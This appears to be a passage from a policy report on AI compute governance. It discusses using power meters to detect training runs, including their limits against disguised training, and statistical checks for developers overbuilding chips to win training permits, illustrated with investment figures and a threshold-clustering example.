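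A government can use power meters to check what a company is running without relying on the company's word. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference usually has no such rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a sensor around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They tested this on real hardware, but a government would find it hard to put sensors on every chip in a large data centre.

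In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a single power meter for the whole building detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. A data centre has 288 five-minute periods a day, so an honest operator would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a day's readings reduces the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent, so officials who ran that test every day at 100 data centres would expect a false alarm roughly every ten days.

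A developer could try to disguise its training. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected 87 per cent of runs within a day. In small experiments, disguises that evaded the meter most of the time made training take about two to four times as much compute. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power readings, and the researchers hadn't checked their model of inference against measurements. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of requests, can also look like training.

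Officials can't use a meter to identify which model a developer is training or how many operations the training has used. If a data centre has a permit for one run, they can't tell from the meter whether the training it detects belongs to that run. Meters are therefore most useful for checking a company's declaration that it does no large-scale training, and for deciding when to send auditors for a closer look.

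### Signs of overbuilding

Chips that stand idle for months are the most obvious sign of overbuilding. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that chips used for training are often busy close to 80 per cent of the time, while the use of inference chips varies with demand. (A busy chip may still run well below its top speed.) If a training centre's chips are busy only 30 per cent of the time, the government should ask why, but the owner may have a good reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips could sit in warehouses because a data centre is waiting for electricity. High use doesn't prove good planning either, since developers may run pointless jobs to keep their permits.

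Officials can also compare the number of chips a developer has with the number its permits let it use. In the model with four developers, the capacity rule led them to build 2.25 chips for each one they could use. Under a cap on training alone, the comparison should leave out chips whose inference revenue covers their cost. Even then, a developer might have spare chips because it is racing its rivals.

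A rush of purchases before officials count chips suggests that developers are adding chips to win permits, but some of those purchases would have happened later anyway. Suppose developers normally install 10,000 chips a month. They install 25,000 a month in the three months before the count and only 2,000 a month in the three months after it. That is 45,000 more than usual before the count and 24,000 fewer afterwards. Developers therefore installed about 21,000 extra chips because of the count, and installed the other 24,000 earlier than they otherwise would have.

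The fourth sign is a cluster of applicants just above a threshold, as happened when cement plants raised their output to keep their free allowances. If a scheme for small permits required developers to have at least 10,000 chips, officials could look for a cluster by sorting the developers by size.

| Chips owned | Developers expected | Developers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000–7,999 | 22 | 22 |
| 8,000–8,999 | 20 | 20 |
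| 9,000–9,999 | 18 | 7 |
| 10,000–10,999 | 16 | 27 |
| 11,000–11,999 | 14 | 14 |
| 12,000–12,999 | 12 | 12 |

Away from the threshold, each group has two fewer developers than the one before. If that pattern held across the threshold, there would be 18 developers in the group just below 10,000 and 16 in the group just above it. Officials find 11 fewer than expected below the threshold and 11 more than expected above it.

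To see whether this could be chance, they look at the 34 developers in those two groups. If the threshold made no difference, each would have a 47 per cent (16 in 34) chance of being in the upper group, and the probability of finding 27 or more there would be about 1 in 9,000.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the cause could still be innocent. For example, suppliers might sell chips in batches of 10,000. Officials should check whether the chip counts clustered this way before they announced the threshold. They should also inspect the chips, because some developers may have overstated how many they have instead of buying more.

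The test can give a clear result even when there is little overbuilding. If 11 developers each bought about 1,000 extra chips to qualify, the total would be only about 11,000. The test doesn't detect overbuilding by developers far above the threshold. It also works poorly for frontier permits, which might attract only two applicants close to the threshold, because both would be just above it by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

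### Why rising investment proves little

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. By the end of April 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. In October, The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* put the figure at $750 billion. Spending rose by more than $300 billion without any training permits. If the United States had introduced permits based on capacity in January 2026, critics could have blamed them for the increase.

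Demand for AI was growing quickly, and each company hoped to get ahead of the others. A shortage also made memory chips much more expensive, according to Mint, so part of the extra money bought the same equipment at a higher price. Checks for overbuilding should therefore track the number of chips as well as the amount spent.

Officials also need to estimate what developers would have built without the permit rule. They could compare developers that the rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose both groups' capacity had been growing by 60 per cent a year. After the rule starts, the covered group grows by 90 per cent and the other by 70. The rule may then account for about 20 points of the covered group's 30-point rise, and something else probably caused the other 10. In a chip shortage, though, the covered developers may have bought chips that the others wanted, so the gap would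 exaggerate how much the rule added to total capacity.

Another country could serve as the comparison if it resembled the first in the things that drive construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a data centre in ten countries and found that the time needed to get it running mattered most. A year's delay reduced the value of a mid-sized American data centre by about $543 million, a bigger loss than if its electricity price had doubled. The United Arab Emirates, at about 22 months, is close to the United States on this measure. However, the United States had around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, so no other country is similar in size. Companies can also move projects between countries, and if an American permit rule drove some projects to the Emirates, construction there would no longer show what would have happened in the United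 States without the rule.

With enough developers, officials could run an experiment to test whether recalculating permit shares leads to overbuilding. For example, they could randomly split 100 small developers into two equal groups, fix the first group's shares for three years, and recalculate the second group's every year from the chips each developer owns. Each group would have its own pool of permits, so that one group's chip purchases didn't reduce the other's share. If the second group bought many more chips than the first, the annual recalculation would be the most likely reason. Four frontier developers would be too few for such an experiment, and they would probably object to being treated differently.
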